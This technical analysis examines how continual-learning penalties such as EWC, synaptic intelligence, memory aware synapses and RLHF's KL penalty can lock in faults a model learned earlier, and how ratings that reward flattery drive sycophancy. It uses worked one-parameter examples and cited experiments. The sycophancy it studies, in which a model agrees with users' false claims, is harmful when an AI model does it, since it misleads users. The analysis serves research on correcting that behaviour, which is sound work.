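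The "skill optimality" assumption is that, before fine-tuning, the model already gives every response exactly the probability that D gives it. The utility lost in fine-tuning then equals the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, averaged over the skill's prompts. For small parameter changes δ, this is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the full model Fisher. This is the EWC penalty with λ = 1 and the interactions between parameters included. Since KL divergence is never negative, no change to the model can improve its alignment under this assumption.

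Without the assumption, the definition of utility gives

utility lost = KL(D‖new model) − KL(D‖old model)

The last term measures how far the old model was from the ideal. Skill optimality sets this term to zero and replaces D with the old model. Suppose the ideal is to agree with 60% of claims, as in the example, and further training lowers the model's probability of agreeing from 0.95 to 0.75. The model's divergence from the ideal falls from 0.56 to 0.05, so utility rises by about 0.50. Its divergence from the old model is 0.14, which would count as a loss of alignment under skill optimality.

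Springer and colleagues call the assumption idealised and stronger than necessary, and in an appendix they give a weaker condition that doesn't require the model to match D exactly. It requires any sufficiently small change δ to reduce utility by at least ½δᵀFδ, minus an allowance proportional to the cube of δ's size.

However, this condition still requires g to be zero. If g is not zero, a small step of length t in the direction that most reduces the loss raises utility roughly in proportion to t. The condition permits a rise of at most order t³, which is less than the actual rise when t is small enough. The weaker condition can therefore cover an imperfect model that no small change would improve, perhaps because the model is too small to do better, but not a sycophantic model that a small change would make less sycophantic.

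The assumption is roughly right for the behaviour that Springer and colleagues tested. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, their two models scored 1.24 and 1.11 before fine-tuning. Training on 100 maths problems raised the first model's score to more than 3.4 but affected the second much less. Staying close to the original would have kept the first model safer. The starting point is worse for sycophancy, because the models in the experiment mentioned earlier usually agreed with users' wrong beliefs.

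Springer and colleagues also propose an "overlap score" for predicting which fine-tuning data will damage safety. It applies the same quadratic formula to changes in the model's weights, using a Fisher matrix computed from 100 safe responses. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones. But none of the seven datasets was designed to improve alignment. A successful correction could get a high score too, because the formula squares the change and loses its direction.

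Some training methods rely on the same assumption. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) penalises changes in directions with high Fisher information, which it describes as "those most prone to misalignment". *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies EWC to safety-trained language models, with λ balancing the old safety behaviour against the new task. Both make sense when the existing behaviour is good. But if a small change in some direction could seriously harm a well-aligned model, one in the same direction might greatly improve a badly aligned model.

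### When ratings count as evidence for flattery

The Bayesian derivation of EWC makes the assumption through the likelihood, p(D_old | θ), which is the probability of the recorded labels given the parameters. The posterior from the old training depends on this likelihood, so if a rater preferred a flattering answer, the rating makes parameters that produce flattery more probable. Bayes' rule does not discount the rating unless the likelihood accounts for how raters go wrong.

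Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply this reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses with high rewards, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The ideal result is

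new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a model is equally likely to agree with a false claim or correct it, and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Here the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58, so the trained model agrees 98% of the time even though the calculation contains no error.

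Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Most work on importance weights tries to improve the approximation. If ratings reward flattery, the target itself is wrong, and a more accurate Fisher matrix cannot fix that.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not fix it either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a reward model with unlimited data. If the model's formula can represent the raters' preferences, it learns them perfectly, and its average reward is higher for agreement exactly when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement.

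To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses increased, the model became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

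*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because the problem is the signal's structure, not its quantity. Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports the point about quantity. But the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, which suggests that preference data can sometimes reward accuracy and better raters could help.

Additional ratings make the posterior cluster more tightly around its centre. In a correctly specified model, the posterior approaches a normal distribution near the true parameter value as data accumulate, with a width determined by the Fisher information (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that when the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates near the setting whose predictions are closest, in KL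 divergence, to the distribution that produced the data. For a model trained on ratings, the ratings are the data, so the posterior converges on the raters' habits, including their mistakes.

In the example, the posterior settles around θ = 2.94, but the value that fits the verified labels is 0.41. After 1,000 ratings, the posterior's precision is 1,000 × 0.0475 = 47.5, which puts the verified value 17.5 standard deviations from the posterior's centre. After 100,000 ratings, it is 175 standard deviations away, because a hundred times as much data makes the posterior ten times narrower around the same wrong value. Huszár's derivation multiplies the Fisher information by the number of old examples, so the extra ratings would also justify a larger λ.

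Even the width of the posterior may be misleading. According to the 2022 review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, the posterior variance under a wrong model does not match the best achievable uncertainty. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* reports that Bayesian classification can fail when some inputs have noisier labels than others. This could well apply to labels from raters who make more mistakes when a user has stated a belief.

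### How much of a correction gets through

A wrong anchor point matters little if the penalty is weak. Suppose the new training data include a correction that, without EWC, would move a parameter from θ* to a better value θ_c. Let the loss for the correction be ½h(θ − θ_c)², where the curvature h measures how strongly the new data pull. EWC adds ½λF(θ − θ*)². The parameter stops where the two pulls balance:

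h(θ_c − θ) = λF(θ − θ*)

Rearranging this gives the share of the correction that the parameter completes:

share = h / (h + λF)

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used λ = 400 for their Atari experiments, but that value is not universal. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried values from 12 to 175 with its own reinforcement-learning agents and found that 25 worked best.

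The table uses h = 1 and the importance weights calculated earlier for a model that agrees with probability 0.95. In the last row, the fault appears in only 1% of the inputs used to compute the weights, and the parameter does not affect the other 99%.

| How the weight was computed | Importance weight | Share corrected, λ = 400 | Share corrected, λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Fisher | 0.0475 | 5% | 46% |
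| Observed-label Fisher, error labelled as an error | 0.9025 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Observed-label Fisher, error approved by raters | 0.0025 | 50% | 94% |
| Model Fisher, fault in 1% of inputs | 0.000475 | 84% | 99% |

So the same fault can be almost locked in place or almost free to change, depending on the labels, the choice of inputs and λ. A rare fault is much easier to correct than a common one, provided it has its own parameters. If the parameter in the last row affected the other 99% of answers just as strongly, and the model were equally confident in them, its weight would rise back to 0.0475 and the share at λ = 400 would fall back to 5%.

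The value h = 1 favors the correction, because the curvature of the loss in the agreeing model never exceeds 0.25. Suppose the new data consist only of false claims labeled "disagree", and training continues until the loss and the penalty balance. With λ = 400 and a weight of 0.0475, the probability of agreeing falls only from 0.950 to 0.948. With a weight of 0.0025, it falls to 0.89. Even with the smallest weight in the table, the model agrees with 53% of false claims.

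These calculations are for a model with one parameter and don't predict how a real language model would behave, where h, λ and F can all differ by orders of magnitude. There are also two ways a correction might succeed despite a strong penalty.

### Outweighing the penalty with new evidence

Enough new evidence will override any finite penalty, since h/(h + λF) approaches 1 as h grows. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) give an example that can be solved exactly, in which a model estimates a single number from noisy observations that arrive one at a time. Each observation increases the precision by the same amount, and the order of the observations doesn't affect the estimate, which is a weighted average of all of them and the initial prior.

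Their first task produces observations centred on −1, and their second produces observations centred on 1. If the initial prior is weak, 110 observations from each task leave the estimate near 0, which fits neither, while 20 from the first and 200 from the second leave it near 0.8. If the first task taught flattery and the second corrected it, that last estimate would mostly reflect the correction. But the same formula gives about −0.8 for 200 flattering observations followed by 20 corrections. A developer with a large archive of old ratings and a small set of verified corrections would be in this position.

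In the Bayesian formula, each new observation adds to the total loss, so h grows with the amount of data. Neural-network training usually averages the loss over the examples, so doubling the number of similar corrections leaves h the same. To give the extra corrections more influence, the developers would have to give the new loss more weight or reduce λ.

To complete 95% of the correction in the first row of the table, h would have to rise from 1 to 361, or λ would have to fall from 400 to about 1.1. Because λ applies to the whole network, lowering it also weakens the protection of good behaviour. With λ at 1.1, an honest habit with the same importance weight would also move 95% of the way if the new data pulled on it with h = 1. Kessler and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, having much more data for the new task causes a network to forget the old one. This forgetting helps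 when the old behaviour was a mistake, but it can also remove skills that the developers wanted to keep.

The model would lose less of those skills if the new data also included good examples of them. But the developers would then be relying more on their choice of examples to preserve the skills, and less on EWC.

### Correcting the model through loosely held parameters

A large network may be able to learn the correction without much change to the parameters that the penalty restricts most. This extends Kirkpatrick and colleagues' argument that a solution to a new task probably lies near the old one. Springer and colleagues also found that a few directions in parameter space accounted for most of the Fisher information on safe responses. This suggests that the penalty would barely restrict movement in many other directions, although some of the concentration may come from using only 100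 responses.

With the full Fisher matrix, however, those free directions do little to help correct a fault that appears in the old inputs. The full penalty approximates a KL penalty on those inputs, so it depends on how much the outputs change, regardless of which parameters change them. A direction is free only if moving along it leaves the old outputs almost the same, but correcting the fault means changing some of them. The free directions are more useful when the fault appears only in inputs that weren't used to calculate the Fisher matrix.

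EWC's usual diagonal approximation leaves another opening, because it ignores how parameters work together. Suppose the agreeing model's score is the sum of n parameters, each with an importance weight of 0.0475. To lower the score by an amount Δ, each parameter only has to fall by Δ/n. The full Fisher penalty is (λ/2) × 0.0475 × Δ², however many parameters share the change. The diagonal penalty is

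(λ/2) × n × 0.0475 × (Δ/n)² = (λ/2) × 0.0475 × Δ² / n

With 100 parameters, the diagonal penalty is 100 times weaker than the full one. At λ = 400 and h = 1, the share of the correction completed rises from 5% to 84%. A large network could therefore correct an error through many small changes, even if EWC holds every parameter fairly firmly.

The same opening weakens the protection of honest answers. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) proves that diagonal EWC can fail even with unlimited data. In the cases the paper constructs, diagonal EWC's error rate across two tasks is at least 1.5 times the best possible rate, whatever the value of λ. The paper also shows that if a model is linear in its parameters and trained with a squared-error loss, using the exact matrix in the penalty with λ = 1 gives the same result as training on the old and new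 data together.

That guarantee also covers the old data's mistakes. Any wrong labels in that data would have exactly as much influence as if the developers had kept them and trained on them again. Better approximations of the matrix therefore help EWC preserve skills more reliably, but they also remove some of the freedom to correct errors that rougher approximations leave by accident.

In Heckel's experiments, a network with 397,510 parameters and EWC learned ten shuffled-pixel digit tasks almost as well as a network trained on all the data at once, but EWC did significantly worse with a much smaller one. Heckel attributes the success on this benchmark partly to the shuffling, which makes the inputs for different tasks nearly independent of each other. A correction to sycophancy doesn't have this advantage because it has to change the model's answers to the same kinds of prompts that produced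 the flattery.

Changing loosely held parameters can also damage other behaviour. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' noise test on Atari showed that parameters can matter even when the Fisher information suggests they do not. Springer and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning that starts in directions with little effect on alignment can curve into sensitive ones, and the movement in those directions grows with the square of the training time. They analyse training without an EWC penalty. The penalty would resist some of this drift, but EWC measures its importance weights at θ*, and they become less accurate as the parameters move. A correction that begins in apparently unimportant parameters could therefore weaken the model's honesty elsewhere.

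## Whether other anchoring penalties share the problem

EWC preserves errors because its penalty is lowest at θ* and its importance weights do not favour right answers. Other anchoring penalties choose the weights differently, or constrain the model's outputs instead of its parameters. Correct answers enter some of these calculations, but only through the labels used in the earlier training or through a reward separate from the penalty.

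### An equal pull on every parameter

The simplest anchoring penalty gives every parameter the same importance weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, and it left their network too little freedom to learn a second task. It penalizes changes to the parameter values themselves. It doesn't use the old data after the old training ends, so correct answers affect the penalty only through their effect on the trained values, θ*.

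A penalty that weights every parameter equally makes rare errors harder to correct than EWC does. In the example with λ = 400 and the model Fisher, the agreeing model completed 84% of the correction for a rare fault with its own parameter, but only 5% for a common one. If every parameter had the common fault's weight, the model would complete only 5% of either correction.

### Synaptic intelligence

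Synaptic intelligence bases importance on the whole course of the old training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, keep a running account for each parameter. At every training step they multiply the parameter's gradient by the distance it moved, which gives roughly how much that move changed the loss. The sum of these changes, with the sign reversed so that a fall in the loss counts as positive, is the parameter's credit ω_i. The importance weight is

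Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

where Δ_i is the parameter's total movement and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σ Ω_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², with c in the role of λ.

Recorded labels can affect the importance Ω in synaptic intelligence, because the training loss depends on them. Suppose the agreeing model starts undecided, at θ = 0, and trains on claims that raters all labelled "agree" until it agrees with probability 0.95. Its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 while θ moves by 2.94, so Ω is about 0.074, whether the claims are true or false. The observed-label Fisher for the same answers is only 0.0025, because their gradient has almost vanished by the end of training. Synaptic intelligence counts the entire fall in the loss, so answers the model has learned well keep their importance, even if they are flattery.

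With verified labels, agreeing with a false claim would raise the loss, and a parameter that did nothing else would earn negative credit, whereas EWC's squared gradients are never negative. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, had to set negative credits to zero to reproduce the published results, which leaves such a parameter free to move. But this helps only if the parameters that produce the error don't also produce correct answers. If 95% of the claims are true and one parameter governs the answers to all of them, the average loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.20, and the resulting weight of 0.057 protects the errors along with the correct answers.

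The sign also matters little in practice. Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and synaptic intelligence uses the same estimate both to move the parameter and to calculate the credit for the move. If g is the true gradient and σ is the random error in the estimate, the calculation squares g + σ, which adds the average of σ² to the credit. This addition is never negative, and in Benzing's measurements it was five to six times as large as the rest of the credit.

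Benzing then separated the two parts and tested them on a sequence of six CIFAR tasks. Standard synaptic intelligence reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 72.5% without the bias and 75.1% with only the bias. The method seems to work mainly because of the bias, a squared quantity that does not depend on whether a parameter's movement helped.

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pretrained network may rely on some parameters that later training barely moves, and that synaptic intelligence underestimates the importance of these parameters. It might therefore fail to protect errors the model learned during pretraining, but also skills.

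### Memory aware synapses

Memory aware synapses, a method by Aljundi and colleagues, uses no labels. It measures how strongly the network's output responds to each parameter. For each input, it calculates how fast the sum of the squared outputs changes with the parameter, then averages the size of that rate over the inputs. Aljundi and colleagues distinguish the function the network has learned from the true function it approximates, and they call the learned one "the target we want to preserve". That target includes any errors the network makes in approximating the true function.

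The calculation needs no labels, so a developer can run it on whatever inputs a deployed model receives. Aljundi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since frequent inputs contribute more and the network can forget what its users never need. But a chatbot's inputs might include many conversations in which it flatters people, and each one would add to the importance weights of the parameters that produce the flattery.

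In the agreeing model, the importance is 2(2p − 1)p(1 − p) for any probability p of at least 0.5. It is 0.086 at p = 0.95, again for true and false claims alike, and zero at p = 0.5. The formula therefore protects a model that is confidently wrong but not one that is rightly undecided. The model Fisher, by contrast, is largest at p = 0.5.

Benzing notes that the released code seems to apply the formula to the raw output scores instead of the probabilities. Liu and Chang analyse that version at the last layer of a classifier, where a weight's importance grows with the size of its class's score, whether the score is positive or negative. A class to which the network gives a very low probability can have a large negative score, so the method strongly resists changes to that class's weights. They call this "redundant protection", because small changes to such a score barely affect the probabilities,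 and they argue that it makes new tasks harder to learn. It could also obstruct a correction when the low-probability class is the right answer, because those weights would have to change.

### What the importance measures have in common

Benzing shows that synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, though they start from different ideas. For memory aware synapses, Benzing argues that when a network is confident, the importance assigned to each weight is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability, whereas the Fisher is the average squared gradient. If the gradients follow a bell curve centred near zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the average square. For synaptic intelligence, the square root comes from Adam, a common training algorithm that divides each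 step by the root of a running average of squared gradients.

The measurements support the argument. The correlation between memory aware synapses and the square root of the Fisher was around 0.9 on shuffled-pixel digits and close to 1 on the CIFAR tasks. EWC reached 73.1% accuracy on the CIFAR tasks, compared with 73.5% when Benzing used the square root of the Fisher and 73.7% with memory aware synapses.

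Taking the square root compresses the differences between penalty weights. Under verified labels, the 361-fold gap between a confident error and a confident correct answer would shrink to 19-fold. A fault that appears in 1% of the inputs and has its own parameter would get a tenth of a common fault's penalty weight instead of a hundredth, making the rare fault harder to correct. The one-tenth figure could apply to synaptic intelligence but not to memory aware synapses, because a gradient that is zero on 99% of inputs is far from normally distributed.

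Kutalev's *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022) compares the importance measures layer by layer in a small network trained on ten shuffled-digit tasks. The correlations among EWC, synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses were all above 0.75. A fourth measure, based on the total signal passing through each connection, had a correlation with the others of about 0.6 near the input and a negative one at the output layer, yet Kutalev reports that it prevents forgetting about as well. So the effectiveness of these penalties may depend less on the exact importances than on the pull towards θ* that they all share.

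### Learning without forgetting

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) preserve a network's outputs instead of its parameters. Before training an image classifier on a new task, they run the old network on the new task's images and record the probabilities it gives for the old task's classes. They then train the network to match both the new labels and the recorded probabilities. The recorded probabilities replace the old labels, so the method doesn't need the old data.

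"Learning without Forgetting" observes that if a network's outputs stayed the same on all relevant images, its accuracy on the old task would also stay the same. Its mistakes would stay the same too. The method uses the old network's answers as training targets even where they are wrong, and the correct labels in the new data apply only to the new task.

In Li and Hoiem's classifiers, the two sets of targets can't contradict each other directly because each task has its own output layer, but a language model uses the same output layer for everything, so they can. Suppose its new training data label a false claim "disagree", while the old model's recorded probability of "agree" is 0.95. If both targets carry equal weight in an ordinary log-probability loss, the loss is lowest when the model agrees with probability 0.475, halfway between 0 and 0.95. A larger network can't avoid this compromise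 by spreading the change over many parameters, as it can with diagonal EWC, because the penalty applies to the output itself.

The method directly protects only the behavior that the new inputs elicit. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that images from a new task may represent the old task poorly. If the new data contain no false claims, the method does nothing directly to preserve how the model responds to such claims.

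### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback also acts on outputs. The training maximises the average of

reward − β KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. If the reference model is honest and the reward favours flattery, the penalty therefore helps to protect honesty.

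The penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the same responses. Only the reward can account for whether a response is correct. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty penalizes the model for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model. When the reference model flatters users, those responses include honest corrections.

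For small changes, this penalty has the same form as EWC's. Write s(y) for the gradient of log p(y|x) at the reference parameters θ*, and K(y) for its matrix of second derivatives. After a small change δ in the parameters,

log p_new(y|x) ≈ log p_old(y|x) + δᵀs(y) + ½ δᵀK(y)δ

The divergence KL(old‖new) is the average of log p_old − log p_new over answers drawn from the old model. Writing E for that average gives

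KL(old‖new) ≈ −δᵀE[s] − ½ δᵀE[K]δ

The first term is zero. Since s is the gradient of p divided by p, its average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The matrix K equals the second derivatives of p divided by p, minus ssᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves E[K] = −E[ssᵀ]. Averaged over the inputs, E[ssᵀ] is the full model Fisher F, so

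KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the divergence in the other order, KL(new‖old). At δ = 0, its slope is also zero and its curvature is also F, so the two orders differ only for larger changes. The derivation does not depend on which answers are correct, so near the reference model the KL penalty is the same for a correction as for an equal change in the wrong direction.

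Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, carry the derivation one step further. They start from the KL divergence on an old task, reach the same quadratic form, and drop the interactions between parameters to get a penalty like EWC's. They also prove a limit on how much the average reward on the old task can change, which is

B √(H × KL / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response, and KL is the average divergence per word or word piece on the old task. Luo and colleagues use this bound to limit forgetting, but it limits improvement equally. If a model gives one-word answers and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a divergence of 0.01 means its accuracy can't rise or fall by more than about 7 percentage points.

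The KL penalty still differs from EWC in ways that matter for errors. Training recomputes the KL penalty on new responses, while EWC computes its importance weights once, at θ*. The KL penalty also acts on the model's outputs and needs no diagonal approximation, so spreading a correction over many parameters does not reduce the penalty.

For large changes, the recomputed penalty can differ greatly from the quadratic one. The table shows the penalty for lowering the agreeing model's probability to 0.5, with λ and β both set to 1.

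| Starting probability of agreeing | EWC with the model Fisher | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 2.76 |

The KL penalty for undoing the most confident error is more than 100 times that for undoing the least confident one, while the two EWC penalties are about the same. In the formula from Korbak and colleagues, training multiplies the old odds by exp(reward/β). For the trained model to agree only half the time, the honest answer's reward therefore has to exceed the flattering answer's by 2.94β if the model initially agreed with probability 0.95, and by 6.9β if that probability was 0.999. With a small β, a modest reward for honesty can achieve this, but the reward has to favour honesty.

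Another difference is that EWC computes its weights from the old data, whereas the usual KL penalty uses the prompts of the current training. Luo and colleagues argue that the KL penalty therefore protects poorly against forgetting unless the old and new prompts are similar, which qualifies the finding of *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. In their experiments with models that handle images and text, the standard penalty failed to reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. If developers try to correct sycophancy by training a model on prompts that provoke it, the penalty discourages changes to the very answers they want to fix, and gives no direct protection to good behaviour on other prompts.

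One alternative to elastic weight consolidation avoids the Fisher calculation by protecting the parameters that moved furthest during earlier tasks. It would also protect parameters that moved far while the model was learning to flatter.

### Moving the anchor after each stage

Language models usually go through several stages of training, so more than one later stage may train against an error from the first. How much of the error remains depends on the anchor point of each new penalty.

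The double counting that Huszár found in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' separate penalties biases the network toward whatever it learned earliest. Experiments may not reveal this bias, because researchers can offset it by tuning λ separately for each task.

*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) introduced online EWC, which builds on Huszár's corrected version of EWC. Like that version, it uses a single moving anchor point and a running total of importance weights. Before adding each new stage's weights, it multiplies the old total by a number γ below 1, so older stages gradually count for less.

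A one-parameter example shows how this affects an error. The first stage wrongly leaves θ at 0, and every later stage trains on the corrective loss ½(θ − 1)². Each stage has an importance weight of 1, and λ = 1. The table shows how much of the correction the model has completed.

| Rounds of correction | Separate penalties | Huszár's single penalty | Online EWC, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
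| 2 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |

With separate penalties, the model never completes more than half of the correction, because each new round adds a pull towards 1 but also another anchor at 0.5, where the previous round stopped. Huszár's version gives the average of all the stages, as training on all the data together would. Online EWC moves faster because it discounts the error's stage with every round, but γ = 0.5 is a strong discount. At 0.95, the value that Schwarz and colleagues used for a sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets, the model would complete 92% of the correction after nine rounds, barely more than with Huszár's version.

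This forgetting depends on how long ago the model learned something, not on whether it was correct. If the first stage taught honesty and the later ones rewarded flattery, the model would lose its honesty at the rate shown in the same table. Schwarz and colleagues remark that each EWC penalty protects a model's behaviour "regardless of the reward scheme of the task". They also rescale the importance weights to protect every task equally, so a stage that taught flattery would be protected as strongly as one that taught arithmetic.

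Huszár also describes a version with separate penalties that avoids the double counting by shifting each anchor to where that stage's data alone would put it. It is meant to let researchers return to an old dataset, drop its penalty and learn it again. Dropping a penalty could also remove the influence of a dataset that proved bad. In the example, dropping the first stage's penalty after one round of correction would leave a single anchor at 1, the fully corrected value. Somebody would still have to identify the bad dataset, and the method would have to store an anchor and a set of weights for every stage.

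Developers can also move the anchor of a KL penalty, by replacing the reference model with the latest model partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets worked better than either starting with a smaller β or shrinking β on a schedule. Suppose a model agrees with false claims with probability 0.95, and the reward favours the honest answer by exactly β. Without resets, the trained model would still agree 87% of the time. With resets, if each round of training reaches its optimum, that falls to 72% after the second round and 49% after the third. If the reward favours flattery instead, each reset allows further training to make the model more flattering.

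| Penalty | What it holds in place | Where correct answers can enter | What happens to an error learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pull | Every parameter equally | Only through θ* | Rare and common errors are equally hard to correct |
| EWC | Parameters that affect the old outputs or losses | Through θ*, and through recorded labels in one version | Protection depends on confidence, frequency and sometimes labels |
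| Online EWC | The same, around the latest parameters | As for EWC | It fades if later stages contradict it |
| Synaptic intelligence | Parameters credited with reducing the old loss | Through the old training labels | It keeps its protection if the labels rewarded it |
| Memory aware synapses | Parameters that affect the outputs most | Only through θ* | Frequent errors get more protection |
| Learning without forgetting | The old model's outputs on new inputs | Only through the old model | It becomes a training target wherever new inputs bring it out |
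| KL penalty | The reference model's outputs on current prompts | Through the reward, outside the penalty | Confident errors need the largest reward to reverse |

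## Experiments on classifiers that learned a bias first

The calculations so far predict that a stronger penalty leaves more of an old fault in place. Testing this requires a network with a known fault, further training that doesn't teach the fault, and a way to measure how much of it remains. Lee, Jung and Moon set up such a test with image classifiers in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), then revised and extended it in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024). The networks are small and old by current standards, but few experiments test the prediction so directly. Standard tests of continual learning don't check whether a network relies on meaningful features, according to *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026), which still uses Lee and colleagues' debiasing remedy as a baseline.

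### A bias planted in the first task

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. If most of the old people in a set of photographs are men, a network may learn to judge age partly by sex. Even if every label is correct, the network will still make mistakes on old women and young men.

For their main test, Lee and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and turned some of the photographs grey. Half the classes in each task were skewed towards colour and half towards grey, with the skew ranging from an even split at bias level 0 to 99% of a class's training images at level 6. A second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network had to tell young from old, and sex was the misleading feature. A third used watermarks, which appear on many of ImageNet's carton pictures, so networks tend to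 classify any watermarked picture as a carton. The 2024 version replaced the watermarks with random noise.

In the basic experiment, a model learned a first task at bias level 0 or 6 and then a second, unbiased task. Any extra bias on the second task when the first was at level 6 therefore came from the first task. Lee and colleagues compared EWC, learning without forgetting and several other methods with plain fine-tuning, which is further training with no protection against forgetting. They ran each method at several strengths, with λ for EWC ranging from 1 to a billion.

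The flip rate measures colour bias as the share of correctly classified test images that a network gets wrong when only their colour is changed. If a network gets 80 images right and 20 of those go wrong when the colour changes, its flip rate is 25%. Changing only the sex of a face is difficult, so the measure for CelebA was the difference in accuracy between men and women of the same age class.

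A penalty that preserves more of the first task usually makes the second harder to learn. Lee and colleagues therefore scored each run by how much accuracy it lost on old tasks, minus how far it fell short of fine-tuning when learning each task. A low score means the network had more stability (keeping what it had learned) relative to plasticity (learning new things). They compared runs with biased and unbiased starts at similar scores.

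### More stability carried more bias forward

Under EWC and the other methods, a biased first task generally led to more bias on the second task than under fine-tuning. The effect mostly grew as the settings favoured stability more. In the colour test, Lee and colleagues found similar accuracy on the second task whether or not the first task was biased, so poor learning of the second task did not cause the extra bias. A milder first-task bias, at level 2 on their scale (a split of about 63% to 37%), also carried over.

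In the colour test each task had its own output layer, so a rule such as "grey means this class" could not pass directly to the second task. The bias must have passed through the shared layers. Lee and colleagues looked for it by comparing the representations of colour and grey images in the last shared layer, using a similarity measure, centred kernel alignment. Under EWC, these representations became less similar as λ increased and as the first task became more biased. The second task did not require this separation, since colour did not predict any of its labels.

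The watermark test suggests the size of the effect, although the figures come from a method that replays old images, not from EWC. With all the first task's images available for replay, adding a watermark changed 16.3% of the correct answers on the second task to wrong ones if the first task had included cartons, and 13.8% if it had not. In the first case, 4.0% of the correct answers changed to "carton".

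The bias also lasted through longer sequences. Lee and colleagues trained networks on a biased first task followed by nine unbiased ones. The flip rate on the tenth task was higher than when the first task was unbiased, especially at settings that favoured stability. The revised experiments gave the same result in most cases. When several tasks shared a bias, it accumulated. In sequences of five tasks trained using learning without forgetting, the flip rate on an unbiased final task rose with the number of biased tasks before it.

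### Bias that survives without a penalty

Some of the old bias can survive without a penalty. After plain fine-tuning in the colour test, the flip rate on the second task was 11.5% when the first task was biased and 10.7% when it was not. This 0.8-point gap, averaged over four runs, is weak evidence by itself.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They trained a network on ImageNet after adding a yellow square to some of its dog photographs, then adapted the network to other sets of images that had no yellow squares. When they added the square to test images, the adapted network misclassified some that it would otherwise have got right. The effect was larger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network. Retraining only the last layer is like applying an extremely strong penalty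 to changes in all the other layers.

The effect can be explained with a linear classifier, in which every training step changes the weights by a multiple of an input. Suppose one weight responds only to a corner pixel that is zero in every new image. Its gradient is then always zero, so the weight keeps its old value however long training continues. In the formula from the earlier section on anchor points, the new data's pull h is zero, so adding or removing the penalty makes no difference.

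The penalty matters more when the new data counteract the bias. Salman and colleagues tested such data by putting yellow squares on the new training images at random, so the square no longer predicted any class. Training on these images removed the bias when every layer could change, but only part of it when the earlier layers were frozen.

Salman and colleagues also found that the number of dog photographs with the square had no clear effect on how much bias survived, even though having more of them made the original network more sensitive to the square. EWC favors the correction of rare faults, but that effect would not appear here because they used no penalty.

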